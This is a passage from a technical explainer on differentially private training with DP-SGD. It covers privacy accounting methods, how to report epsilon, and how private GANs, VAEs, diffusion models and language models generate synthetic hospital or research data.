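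The same calculation shows how the noise has to scale. When q is small, the log moment of one step is at most about q²λ²/σ². Substituting this into the formula and choosing the best λ gives an ε of about 2q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ. In other words, the noise multiplier must be of order

σ ≈ q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Abadi and colleagues prove this up to a constant factor, provided ε is below a constant times q²T. With strong composition, σ would need an extra factor of √(ln(T/δ)).

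Quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε, which closely matches the increase from 1.26 to 2.55. Doubling the number of patients, with the same batch size and number of steps, halves ε because it halves q. A large hospital can therefore give a much better privacy guarantee than a small hospital for a generator of the same quality.

Batch size is harder to choose. For a fixed number of epochs and a fixed σ, quadrupling the batch size doubles ε but cuts the noise in the average gradient to a quarter. In 2016, batches of about √N records worked best, or around 245 for a dataset of 60,000. Practitioners have since moved towards much larger batches, and Ponomareva and colleagues say that private training needs large batches to tolerate the noise.

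### The Gaussian approximation

Bu and colleagues derived a formula that needs no search over λ. It describes the whole run in terms of Gaussian DP, with the parameter

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the 100-epoch example, q√T = 1, so μ = √(e^(1/16) − 1) = 0.254. The attacker's task is then like telling apart two Gaussians with means only 0.254 apart. To convert μ into ε and δ, they use

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

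where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 0.94, which is lower than the moments accountant's 1.26. It is also almost the same as the 0.93 for a single step that is certain to include Alice. By this estimate, 10,000 steps with a 1% chance of including her cost about as much as one step with a 100% chance.

However, 0.94 is not a guarantee, because the formula relies on a central limit theorem, which says that the total privacy loss approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of steps grows. The match is imperfect for any finite number of steps, and δ depends on rare, large losses, where such approximations tend to be least accurate. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) notes that the results are approximations, not strict upper bounds. In *Numerical Composition of Differential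 Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) computed close upper and lower bounds on the true ε for a run with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8. They found that the Gaussian approximation can significantly understate ε, while the moments accountant significantly overstates it.

The error can be large in short runs. *How to DP-fy ML* gives an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The table compares the paper's figures for two other accountants, explained below, with the result of Bu and colleagues' formula for the same settings.

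| Method | Epsilon after 1 epoch | Epsilon after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi DP | 1.2 | 4.95 |
| Privacy loss distribution | 0.59 | 4.62 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.37 | 4.48 |

The approximation is more than a third below the value from the privacy loss distribution after one epoch, but only 3% below it after 100 epochs. The formula is useful for planning a training run, but a publisher should not report its result as the privacy guarantee.

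### Later accountants

The moments accountant soon became part of a more general framework, Rényi DP, which Mironov published in 2017. Rényi DP uses Rényi divergence to measure the gap between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. At order λ + 1, this divergence is the log moment divided by λ, so the calculation is essentially the same. Researchers later found better ways to convert the result into ε and δ. One conversion now common in software lowers the ε of 1.26 to about 1.04 without changing the training.

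Some precision is still lost in the conversion. Privacy loss distribution (PLD) accounting avoids this by keeping the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. Losses from successive steps add up, so the distribution for the full run is a convolution of the distributions for the steps, which a computer can calculate quickly with the fast Fourier transform. If Y is the total privacy loss, then for any ε,

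δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Y))].

Software has to approximate the privacy loss distribution (PLD) on a grid of values, but it can round the values so that any error overstates the privacy loss, and the reported ε is still an upper bound. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with Google's open-source library. *Connect the Dots* (2022), which introduced that rounding method, notes that PLDs also cover algorithms whose privacy loss has no finite moments, for which Rényi DP does not work.

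In 2026, PLD accounting is the usual choice for new analyses of DP-SGD. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) associates Rényi DP with early analyses and PLDs with recent ones. JAX-Privacy, Google's current library for private training, builds on the company's accounting software (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026, *JAX-Privacy*). Many published values of ε still come from Rényi DP, though. When comparing two generators, it helps to check which accountant produced each ε, because the one-epoch run in the table has an ε of 1.2 or 0.59 depending on the accountant.

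PLD accounting is not always the best option. Ganev and colleagues warn that it generally gives no valid bound when the privacy budget used at each step depends on earlier results. This does not affect a DP-SGD run with settings fixed in advance. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, shows that a Rényi accountant can give a smaller ε than a PLD accountant when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets are defined by replacement, even though its conversion to ε is less precise. Both accountants work with a worst-case pair of distributions. A PLD accountant needs one pair that covers every value of ε, whereas a Rényi accountant can use the worst pair for each order, which can be less pessimistic. The improvement depends on the settings, and PLD accounting remains better for some of them.

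### Reporting more than one epsilon

A DP-SGD run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, in which δ shrinks as ε grows. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a publisher leaves out by reporting a single point on that curve. In one example, an image classifier is trained with σ = 9.4, T = 2,000 and q = 0.33. Its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ guarantees only that an attacker who accepts a 10% false-positive rate can identify at most 99.95% of the training records. The full curve lowers that limit to 61%.

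A second problem is that values of ε at different δ cannot be compared directly. Gomez and colleagues note that a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

They propose that publishers report μ from Gaussian DP instead. To avoid the error of the central limit formula, they compute the exact curve with a numerical accountant and then find the smallest μ that doesn't overstate privacy at any point on it. For the classifier, their measure of the worst mismatch with the curve is 0.1% for this μ, against 21.7% for a single ε and δ.

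This also means that a DP-SGD run with ε = 8 may let an attacker's confidence rise to the belief limits for pure DP only in very rare cases. The hospital can establish this only from the full curve or a safe μ, because the worse algorithm can have the same ε and δ.

### What the analysis lets the attacker see

The total ε holds even against an attacker who sees all T noisy gradients, because composition accounts for the output of every step. Abadi and colleagues also assume that this attacker knows the training procedure and may control all the training data except the record under attack. By post-processing, the same guarantee covers the final weights and the synthetic patients.

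Even this attacker must not see who was in each batch. Suppose the hospital published its sampling log and Alice's record had been in 100 of the 10,000 batches. The attacker could then ignore the other 9,900, and the amplification from sampling would be lost. μ would be √100/4 = 2.5, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would rise from about 1 to about 13. The hospital must also keep the exact gradients and the random numbers used as noise secret.

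The accounting can't be improved much against an attacker this strong. Gomez and colleagues report that the bounds from numerical accountants nearly match the leakage found in privacy audits where the auditors could choose the entire training set, often a very artificial one. McKenna and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that an attacker has powers such as seeing every saved model, and say that realistic attacks often find far less leakage than ε allows. Analyses in which the attacker sees only the final model can give a smaller ε, but Bok notes that they need restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss function, which neural networks do not satisfy.

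### How accurate are the models?

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on image classifiers, not generators. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The table gives the share of test images that each model classified correctly, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 95% | – | 97% | 98.3% |
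| CIFAR-10 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% | 80% |

Abadi and colleagues first trained the lower layers of the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs that they treated as public, and used DP-SGD only for the upper layers. The 80% accuracy is for the same design trained without privacy. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers at the time reached about 96.5%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same ε and δ and no outside data, using a deeper network and much larger batches. Some of the gains since 2016 have come from accounting alone, because a tighter bound on privacy loss lets a publisher add less noise for the same ε.

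Models trained with DP-SGD have also grown, from at most a few million parameters in 2016 to a billion in VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained from scratch with JAX-Privacy. DP-SGD remains slower than ordinary training because the program has to clip every record's gradient separately. In McKenna and colleagues' tests on a single graphics card, JAX-Privacy processed between 41% and 100% as many records per second as the same software without privacy. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the range was 62% to 75%. These figures exclude the extra computation for the larger batches and longer training that private models often need.

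## How is DP-SGD applied to each kind of generator?

In a classifier trained with DP-SGD, every trained parameter is updated directly from private records. Some generators, however, have two networks, only one of which receives real records, and others start from a model pretrained on public data. Clipping and noise are necessary for any parameter whose updates use private records directly. The other parameters need neither, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

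### GANs

In a GAN, only the discriminator takes real records as input. In each round, it learns to score a batch of real records above a batch of synthetic ones, and the generator then learns to produce records that score higher. The generator's gradient depends on its random inputs and the two networks' current parameters, but not directly on any patient's record. If the hospital trains the discriminator with DP-SGD, training the generator is therefore post-processing, and the generator has the same ε and δ.

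Adding noise to both networks would have no benefit. *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018), which introduced a private GAN called dp-GAN, also argues that the privacy loss would be hard to calculate tightly because the two networks train against each other, and that the excess noise would ruin the models.

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early design called DPGAN, in which the discriminator takes several noisy steps for each step of the generator. Instead of clipping gradients, DPGAN forces each of the discriminator's weights back into a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after every step. Xie and colleagues prove that this also limits the length of each record's gradient, but the limit grows with the number of connections between layers. For a discriminator with two layers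 of 100 nodes, their formula gives a limit of about 200 if the activations and their slopes are at most 1. The noise has to be proportional to this limit, even if real gradients are usually much shorter. dp-GAN clips the gradients themselves, as DP-SGD normally does, so its designers can choose a lower limit.

DPGAN's formal guarantee is also incomplete. Xie and colleagues prove a lemma for one round of discriminator steps, then derive their theorem about the finished generator from it without adding up the privacy loss over all rounds. Their run on the MNIST digits had 500,000 rounds. Since ε grows at least with the square root of the number of steps, the total would be at least 700 times the value for one round. They note that the moments accountant can compute this total, but their theorem does not include it, so their reported values of ε, from 0.72 to 11.5, are hard to compare with later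 ones.

DPGAN was also tested on MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients. Each row combines all of one patient's admissions and records which of 1,071 diagnosis groups the patient ever had, so the privacy unit is a whole patient rather than a single admission. With more noise, the synthetic disease frequencies moved further from the real ones, and classifiers trained to predict one diagnosis from the others became less accurate.

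Researchers often need labelled records, such as scans marked with a diagnosis. A conditional GAN generates them by giving both of its networks a label as an extra input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) describes a private version called DP-CGAN, which splits the discriminator's loss into one part for real records and one for generated records. It clips each part's gradients separately and then adds them. DP-CGAN protects the networks, but the label frequencies also come from private data and need separate protection.

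Another variant, GS-WGAN, trains its discriminator on real records without noise and clips and perturbs only the gradient that passes from the discriminator to the generator. For an MNIST digit, this gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, whereas the discriminator may have many thousands of parameters. However, the discriminator itself is not private, so the hospital must never publish it.

### Why batch normalisation breaks the analysis

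Many image networks, including common GAN designs, use batch normalisation to keep training stable. It subtracts the batch's mean from each value and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. A record's gradient then depends on the other records in the batch, but DP-SGD's privacy guarantee assumes that it does not.

If Alice joins a batch of 99 other patients, the privacy analysis assumes that she adds one vector of length at most C to the sum of the gradients. With batch normalisation, she also changes the other 99 gradients. Clipping keeps each one within length C, but it can still change by up to 2C by reversing direction. In the worst case the sum shifts by 199C, and noise designed to hide a shift of C is far too small. Batch normalisation layers also store running averages of the private batches for use after training, and DP-SGD adds no noise to these.

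The usual solution is to normalise within a single record, as group normalisation and layer normalisation do. A GAN's generator can keep batch normalisation, because its batches contain only synthetic records. But the discriminator can't compare real records within a batch, which some GANs do to check that the generator's output is varied enough.

### How well private GANs work

GANs are hard to train even without privacy. The two networks can fall out of balance, or the generator can settle on a few outputs that fool the discriminator, a failure called mode collapse. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) suspect that clipping and noise make both problems worse.

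The early results were poor. Researchers usually measure how useful synthetic images are by training a classifier on them and testing it on real ones. According to the comparison by Dockhorn and colleagues, a classifier trained on DP-CGAN's digits recognised only 63% of real MNIST digits. DP-CGAN's privacy guarantee was ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with one image as the privacy unit.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DPImageBench*, report 92.7% accuracy for a GAN whose discriminator they trained with DP-SGD. The ε and the privacy unit are the same, and δ is smaller, at about 1.7 in a million. A classifier trained on the real digits reaches 99.7%. The improvement comes partly from stronger classifiers and partly from better training settings. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) showed the importance of those settings. On CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of colour photograph, the same type of GAN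 reached 30.5%, compared with about 93% for real images and 10% for guessing.

Reducing ε from 10 to 1 lowered these two results by only 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points. If noise were the main obstacle, a tenfold change in ε should have lowered them more, so the instability of GANs is probably a large part of the problem.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns a patient's record into a Gaussian distribution over short codes, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the record from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian. After training, the hospital can draw a code from the standard Gaussian and decode it into an invented patient's record.

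The encoder takes each real record as input, and the decoder's error is the difference between its output and that record. Neither network is post-processing of the other, so DP-SGD has to cover both. For each record, it joins the two networks' gradients into one vector, clips that vector to length C and adds noise to every entry. The encoder's gradient takes up part of the clipping norm, even though the hospital doesn't need the encoder for sampling. Discarding the encoder after training is sensible but does not reduce ε in the standard analysis.

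Early in training, a VAE's codes carry only a weak signal about the records. If the noise from DP-SGD hides that signal, the decoder can reduce its loss by ignoring the code and producing much the same average record every time. Even when trained without differential privacy, VAEs tend to produce blurry images.

Some researchers have tried to simplify the private part of the training. Dockhorn and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Acs and colleagues that trains VAEs on clusters of the data found with differential privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues exclude a two-phase VAE method by Takagi and colleagues (2021) because its privacy proof relies on the Wishart mechanism for adding noise. The mechanism's proposers had withdrawn it after it turned out to leak private information.

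VAEs now play a small part in research on private image generation. Gong and colleagues left VAE-based methods out of their benchmark because other methods perform better, so it has no VAE figures to compare with those for GANs. In *SoK*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several types of generator on faces, skin conditions and chest X-rays. The diffusion models they tested generally offered a better combination of useful images and resistance to membership inference than the VAEs and GANs.

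### Diffusion models

A diffusion model usually has only one network to train, the denoiser. It learns to recover real images after Gaussian noise has been added at a random level. All its parameters are trained on real images, so DP-SGD clips and perturbs the whole gradient. The noise in the images is part of the learning task and does not count towards the privacy guarantee. Sampling uses only random noise and the trained denoiser, so it is post-processing.

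Dockhorn and colleagues were the first to train diffusion models with DP-SGD. They expected these models to tolerate noise better than GANs for two reasons. A diffusion model's loss is a simple squared error, with no opposing network. Its denoiser also makes many small corrections, each of which is easier to learn than turning a seed into an image in one step, as a GAN's generator must. In a test on two-dimensional toy data, the denoiser was a much smoother function than a GAN's generator.

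The main difficulty is that an image's gradient varies greatly with the noise level that happens to be drawn. Ordinary training evens this out over a very large number of steps, but with DP-SGD every step costs privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues instead use each image at K random noise levels within one step, a technique they call noise multiplicity. The loss for image xᵢ becomes

lossᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ λ(tₖ) · ‖D(xᵢ + nₖ, tₖ) − xᵢ‖²,

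where tₖ is a noise level, nₖ is the noise drawn at that level, D is the denoiser and λ sets how much each level counts. DP-SGD takes the gradient of this average and clips it once.

Averaging does not increase the privacy loss because the image still contributes a single vector of length at most C. The privacy loss of a step depends on how far one image can shift the sum and on how much noise DP-SGD adds, and K changes neither. Averaging must come before clipping, because if the program clipped the K gradients separately and then added them, one image could shift the sum by as much as KC.

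Increasing K takes more computing time but does not weaken the privacy guarantee. On MNIST at ε = 1, increasing K from 1 to 32 reduced the FID from 76.9 to 34.8 and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated digits from 91.7% to 94.4%. The improvement levels off at around K = 32. According to *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025), a 2023 method achieved a further gain by also altering the image at random in each of the K repetitions. These alterations do not weaken the privacy guarantee either, for the same reason.

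Noise also affects the choice of network size. For a model with d parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of σC√d, where σ is the noise multiplier. Dockhorn and colleagues used 1.75 million parameters for MNIST, so the noise is about 1,300C long when σ = 1. The sum of their 4,096 clipped gradients is at most 4,096C long, which it reaches only if they all point the same way. The best non-private diffusion models for CIFAR-10 had more than 100 million parameters, for which the noise would be about 10,000C long at the same σ. Smaller networks worked better in Dockhorn and colleagues' experiments, but researchers training private classifiers have found that larger models can do better.

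Two other choices made a large difference:

- **Noise levels in training.** High levels teach the overall shape of an image and low levels teach the details. At ε = 0.2, a schedule that favoured high levels led to a classifier accuracy of 84.4% on MNIST, against 49.2% for a schedule that normally works very well.
- **Randomness in sampling.** Adding fresh noise while generating an image helps to correct the denoiser's errors. At ε = 1, this reduced the FID from 50.4 to 34.2, although the classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.9%.

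With all these changes, Dockhorn and colleagues reached 95.3% on MNIST at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with one image as the privacy unit. The best earlier result in their comparison was 81.5%.

They also trained the same classifier directly on the real digits with DP-SGD, and it did worse than with synthetic data, reaching only 88.2%. This baseline is weak, because the classifier of Abadi and colleagues had reached 90% at ε = 0.5 in 2016. For logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, direct training was better than synthetic data at every ε they tried.

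### Pretraining on public images

The largest improvement since then has come from pretraining on public data. PDP-Diffusion first trains the denoiser on public images without DP-SGD, then continues on the private images with DP-SGD. The denoiser learns general features such as edges, textures and objects from the public images, so the private steps only have to adapt it. The privacy guarantee covers only the private images.

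Later methods refined this approach. DP-LDM uses a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in an autoencoder's compressed codes instead of in the pixels. The autoencoder is pretrained, and DP-SGD updates only selected parts of the denoiser. DP-LoRA trains only small additions to the denoiser. PrivImage uses a little of the privacy budget to choose the public images. It counts how often each kind of object appears in the private images, adds noise to the counts and pretrains only on public images that match.

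The table shows Gong and colleagues' results for classifiers trained on synthetic images, measured as the percentage of real test images classified correctly. EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten types of land. The privacy unit is one image, added or removed, and δ ranges from 1.7 to 4.8 in a million across the datasets.

| Training images | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | EuroSAT, ε = 1 | EuroSAT, ε = 10 |
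|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, no public data | 92.4 | 92.7 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Diffusion, no public data | 89.2 | 97.7 | 28.9 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 72.8 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 94.5 | 97.4 | 59.3 | 70.1 | 46.6 | 73.8 |
| DP-LoRA | 82.2 | 97.1 | 64.6 | 77.2 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
| PrivImage | 94.0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 78.4 | 47.3 | 71.0 |
| Real images, no privacy | 99.7 | 99.7 | about 93 | about 93 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

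The last row gives the result for real images, so the difference between it and the other rows includes losses that even a non-private generator would cause.

On CIFAR-10, public pretraining roughly doubled the accuracy of the diffusion model. The model had already seen very similar images, because photographs of animals and vehicles are common in public collections such as ImageNet. On EuroSAT, whose images look quite different, PDP-Diffusion did no better at ε = 1 than a diffusion model without public data. DP-LoRA did much better there, but it was the weakest of the methods on MNIST at the same ε. Good results on CIFAR-10 therefore don't guarantee good results on a hospital's unusual scans.

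CIFAR-100 is harder still, with 100 classes and 450 training images in each. The best accuracy in the benchmark at ε = 10 was 33.2%, compared with 74.6% for real images.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. The diffusion model without public data reached 89.2% on MNIST at ε = 1 in this benchmark, but 95.3% in its designers' tests. For DP-LDM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, Gong and colleagues measured an FID of 47.4, while Cheng and colleagues list 8.4. Gong and colleagues standardised the network designs, pretraining data and settings, which makes their comparison fairer but may not show each method at its best.

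Gong and colleagues also found a common mistake in earlier evaluations. Several papers trained a classifier on synthetic images and kept the version that scored highest on the real test images. This inflates the result and uses private data without accounting for the privacy loss. Gong and colleagues instead used a separate set of real images to choose the version, and added noise to the scores. At ε = 1, accuracy fell by 1.33% on average.

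### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. To produce synthetic text, a hospital would take a model pretrained on public text and fine-tune it on its clinical notes with DP-SGD. Each note counts as one example. The program averages the prediction errors over all the note's tokens, computes one gradient and clips it. Clipping limits a note's influence on a training step, however long the note is, but a patient with five notes can contribute five gradients. The guarantee therefore applies to each note separately rather than to all of a patient's notes together.

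The hospital can then generate text from the tuned model by drawing one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. Sampling is post-processing, whatever the settings. Ponomareva and colleagues consider private fine-tuning the method that produces the best text when there is enough private text and computing power.

Most such models are so large that updating all their parameters with DP-SGD takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-8 correction is the product of a 1,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1,000 matrix, so it has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. DP-SGD computes, clips and adds noise to gradients only for these parameters, which makes the typical noise vector about eight times shorter. The unchanged weights come from public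 training, so the private notes cannot affect them.

Private fine-tuning became the standard approach to synthetic text after a 2023 paper by Yue and colleagues. Early versions often used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and came to be seen as a weak baseline. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2025) found that the same method works much better with a stronger base model. The noise still lowers the quality of the text, and *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examines its effects on text length, vocabulary variety and grammar.

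### Attributes first, then text

Plain fine-tuning has to learn everything from noisy gradients, including simple facts such as how many notes concern heart disease. Counting is a much easier way to learn such facts privately, since one note changes a count by at most 1. A method called CTCL therefore assigns each text to a topic, adds noise to the topic counts and fine-tunes a model to write text on a given topic.

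Hu and colleagues found that CTCL works badly on specialised data. Its topics come from Wikipedia, and it linked a clinical note about a child's swollen jaw to the keywords "fossil" and "dinosaur". Their main dataset has 28,846 abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers. CTCL divides these among 1,827 topics, an average of only about 16 abstracts each. The noise added to each topic's count has a standard deviation of 10, so many topics with no abstracts end up with a positive count.

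Their own design, ACTG, replaces the topic with a small table of attributes chosen for the dataset:

1. A language model reads each private abstract and fills in eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data.
2. AIM, a method that adds noise to counts and does not use DP-SGD, learns to generate synthetic rows of attributes.
3. DP-SGD fine-tunes a second language model, with LoRA, to write an abstract that fits a given row.
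4. To produce a synthetic abstract, ACTG draws a synthetic row and gives it to the tuned model.

Steps 2 and 3 both use private data, so their privacy losses add up. Step 1 adds no privacy loss because an abstract's attributes depend only on that abstract, so changing one abstract changes one row. However, the model that fills in the attributes receives the private text. Hu and colleagues used a Google model over the internet and assumed the provider was trustworthy. When they replaced it with an open model on their own machines, the quality of the synthetic text was almost the same, so a hospital could use the method without sending its notes to anyone.

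The abstracts used to test ACTG were all published after August 2024, when the training data of its base model, Gemma 3 1B, ended. A model that had already seen the abstracts could reproduce them well without learning anything from the private training. With one abstract as the privacy unit, ε = 1 and δ of about 3.4 in a million, ACTG reached a MAUVE score of 0.775. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, and a score of 1 means no measured difference. The full method improved on earlier work by about 20%. On 240,294 clinical notes, ACTG also did better than plain private fine-tuning.

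At ε = 1, the abstracts matched an average of 53% of the attributes requested in the model's instructions, compared with 66% without privacy. Starting from a version of Gemma already trained to follow instructions did not help. The match was 50%, and MAUVE fell to 0.419, probably because that version had learned a general chatbot style unlike that of a scientific abstract.

Hu and colleagues recovered most of the lost control with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each attribute its text matched. This training used only synthetic attributes and generated text, so ε did not increase. At first the model learned to write single sentences that mentioned every attribute but were nothing like abstracts. To prevent this, they also trained it on its own earlier output, choosing the best of nine attempts for each row.

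MAUVE scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues show that the score depends on the model that converts the texts into numbers, and that weaker models give higher scores. Many of the models used in earlier work also read only the first 75 to 256 tokens of each text, while the average bioRxiv abstract has about 300.

Better accounting has since improved the same design. Hu and colleagues relied on Rényi DP because AIM sets the budget for each count as it runs, which ruled out the usual PLD accounting. Ganev and colleagues bounded AIM's privacy loss with Gaussian DP and combined that bound with a PLD for the fine-tuning. In an example with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this lowered the noise multiplier for DP-SGD from 2.34 to 2.18. When they repeated the bioRxiv experiment, the MAUVE scores were consistently higher for the same ε.

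## Does publishing samples but not the model give more privacy?

The post-processing property guarantees that a synthetic table leaks no more than the model that produced it, but the table may leak much less. For example, a generator that returns the same record whatever its seed and parameters leaks nothing through its samples, even if it was trained with an ε of 100. The ε of a DP-SGD run is therefore only an upper bound on the leakage from the hospital's table, and the hospital might hope to prove a tighter one.

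A hospital that publishes only the table hides the intermediate models from training, the final weights and the seeds. Researchers have looked for privacy amplification from hiding each of these. They have found it for simple models, but no result so far gives a lower ε for a neural network trained with DP-SGD in the usual way.

### Hiding the training steps

Standard accounting assumes that every intermediate model is public, although publishers normally delete them. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) showed that for some training procedures, keeping the intermediate models secret greatly strengthens the guarantee. Suppose one step uses Alice's record, which moves the parameters a short distance, and k more steps follow without it. Each of these steps adds fresh noise. If the steps never move any two sets of parameters further apart, the gap between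 the runs with and without her record cannot grow, while the noise that hides it builds up.

The privacy loss in Rényi DP is proportional to the squared gap divided by the noise variance. If an attacker sees only the result k steps later, the loss is therefore about 1/k of the original. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) gives the rule in this simple form. After 100 further steps, the Rényi loss from Alice's step is about 1% of what it was. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of the Rényi loss, ε falls to about a tenth of its original value.

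The condition on the steps holds if the loss function is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the learning rate is not too high. If the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), each step also shrinks the gap by a constant factor. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the amplification then improves exponentially.

DP-SGD uses Alice's record many times, possibly including the last step, so the total is harder to work out. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved this for smooth convex losses when the program forces the parameters back into a bounded region after every step. In the notation used for DP-SGD above, with B for the diameter of the region, the Rényi loss is proportional to

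(q²/σ²) · min(T, T₀), where T₀ = N·B/(ηC).

Up to T₀ steps, this is the same as ordinary composition. After that, the loss stops growing even if training continues. Altschuler and Talwar also proved that no analysis can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

Their proof covers only the last T₀ steps. When those steps begin, the runs with and without Alice are at most B apart, because both are inside the region. The privacy loss is the ordinary loss from those steps plus the loss from the initial gap, which the noise in those steps has to hide. Counting more steps increases the ordinary loss but reduces the loss from the gap, because there is more noise to hide it. T₀ is roughly the number of steps at which the two losses are equal.

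T₀ is large in practice. With 100,000 records, batches of 1,000, C = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a region of diameter 1, T₀ is a million steps, or 10,000 epochs, ignoring constants. A run of 10,000 steps would gain nothing from the theorem. For strongly convex losses, T₀ grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so the gain can come much sooner.

Without a bounded region, hiding the steps can add almost no privacy, even for a convex loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) cites a result by Choquette-Choo and colleagues for linear losses, whose gradients do not depend on the parameters. The final model then leaks as much as a single Gaussian mechanism with noise σ√T, in which Alice's record causes a shift equal to the number of batches that included her. In the earlier example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, her record is in about 100 batches and the noise is 400, so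 the ratio of shift to noise is about 0.25. The Gaussian approximation for an attacker who sees every step gave almost the same value, μ = 0.254.

The amplification also applies to the last model, but not necessarily to an average of several models, and diffusion models commonly generate images from a running average of their weights. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the first k steps only add noise to the parameters, and every later step resets them to zero before adding noise. The last model contains no information about the starting point, but the average includes k early models that all contain it. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, each adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is just enough in total to hide a difference of 1 between two possible starting points. If k = 100, that difference grows to 100 in the sum of the models,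 while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 6.

### Hidden steps in neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so two almost identical sets of parameters can move toward different local minima. Altschuler and Talwar therefore thought that convexity appeared essential, and that any result without it would need new techniques.

*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proved that the privacy loss levels off, without assuming convexity or smoothness, if the parameters stay in a bounded region. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proved a similar result using Rényi DP. It also assumes a bounded region, and that the gradient does not change too abruptly as the parameters change. The privacy loss takes longer to level off than in the convex case and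 ends up higher.

Chien and Li's formula for smooth losses gives a much weaker result without convexity, because the gap between two runs can grow at every step by a factor of 1 + ηM, where M limits how fast the gradient changes. Noise added later therefore does less to hide the original gap. If ηM = 0.01, all later steps together hide the gap only as well as 50 steps would in the convex case. With the same settings as before and σ = 4, this bound levels off so high that ordinary composition would take billions of steps to reach it. According to *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025), doubling the region's diameter doubles the bound for convex losses but quadruples it for non-convex ones.

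Annamalai proved that no amplification result can hold for every loss function. An attacker who sees all the steps can calculate how much better the noisy gradient at each step fits a run with Alice than a run without her, and add up the results. Annamalai designed a loss function whose gradient does this calculation during training and stores the running total in the parameters, so the final model contains the result of the best possible attack on all the steps. In an audit, the leakage from the final model exactly matched the theoretical limit for DP-SGD.

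This does not contradict the results for bounded regions, because Annamalai's version of DP-SGD lets the parameters take any value. Nobody would train a generator with Annamalai's loss function. Audits of models with ordinary losses have mostly found less leakage from the final model than ε allows, which led some researchers to expect that a tighter bound could be proved. But Annamalai notes that two of these audits found leakage close to what ε allows when every step used all the records. A tighter bound for neural networks would have to rely on a property that real losses have and Annamalai's lacks, and a publisher would have to check that its own network has that property.

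### When the attacker chooses the seed

Hiding the weights gives no protection in the worst case if outsiders can choose the seeds. Pierquin and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a linear generator, which multiplies a seed z of d numbers by a parameter table V to produce a record Vz of n numbers. V has n rows and d columns, and we call d the width of the model. The researchers fitted V by regularised linear regression, which limits the effect of one training record on the parameters, and then added Gaussian noise once to every parameter. All distances below are in units of this noise's standard deviation.

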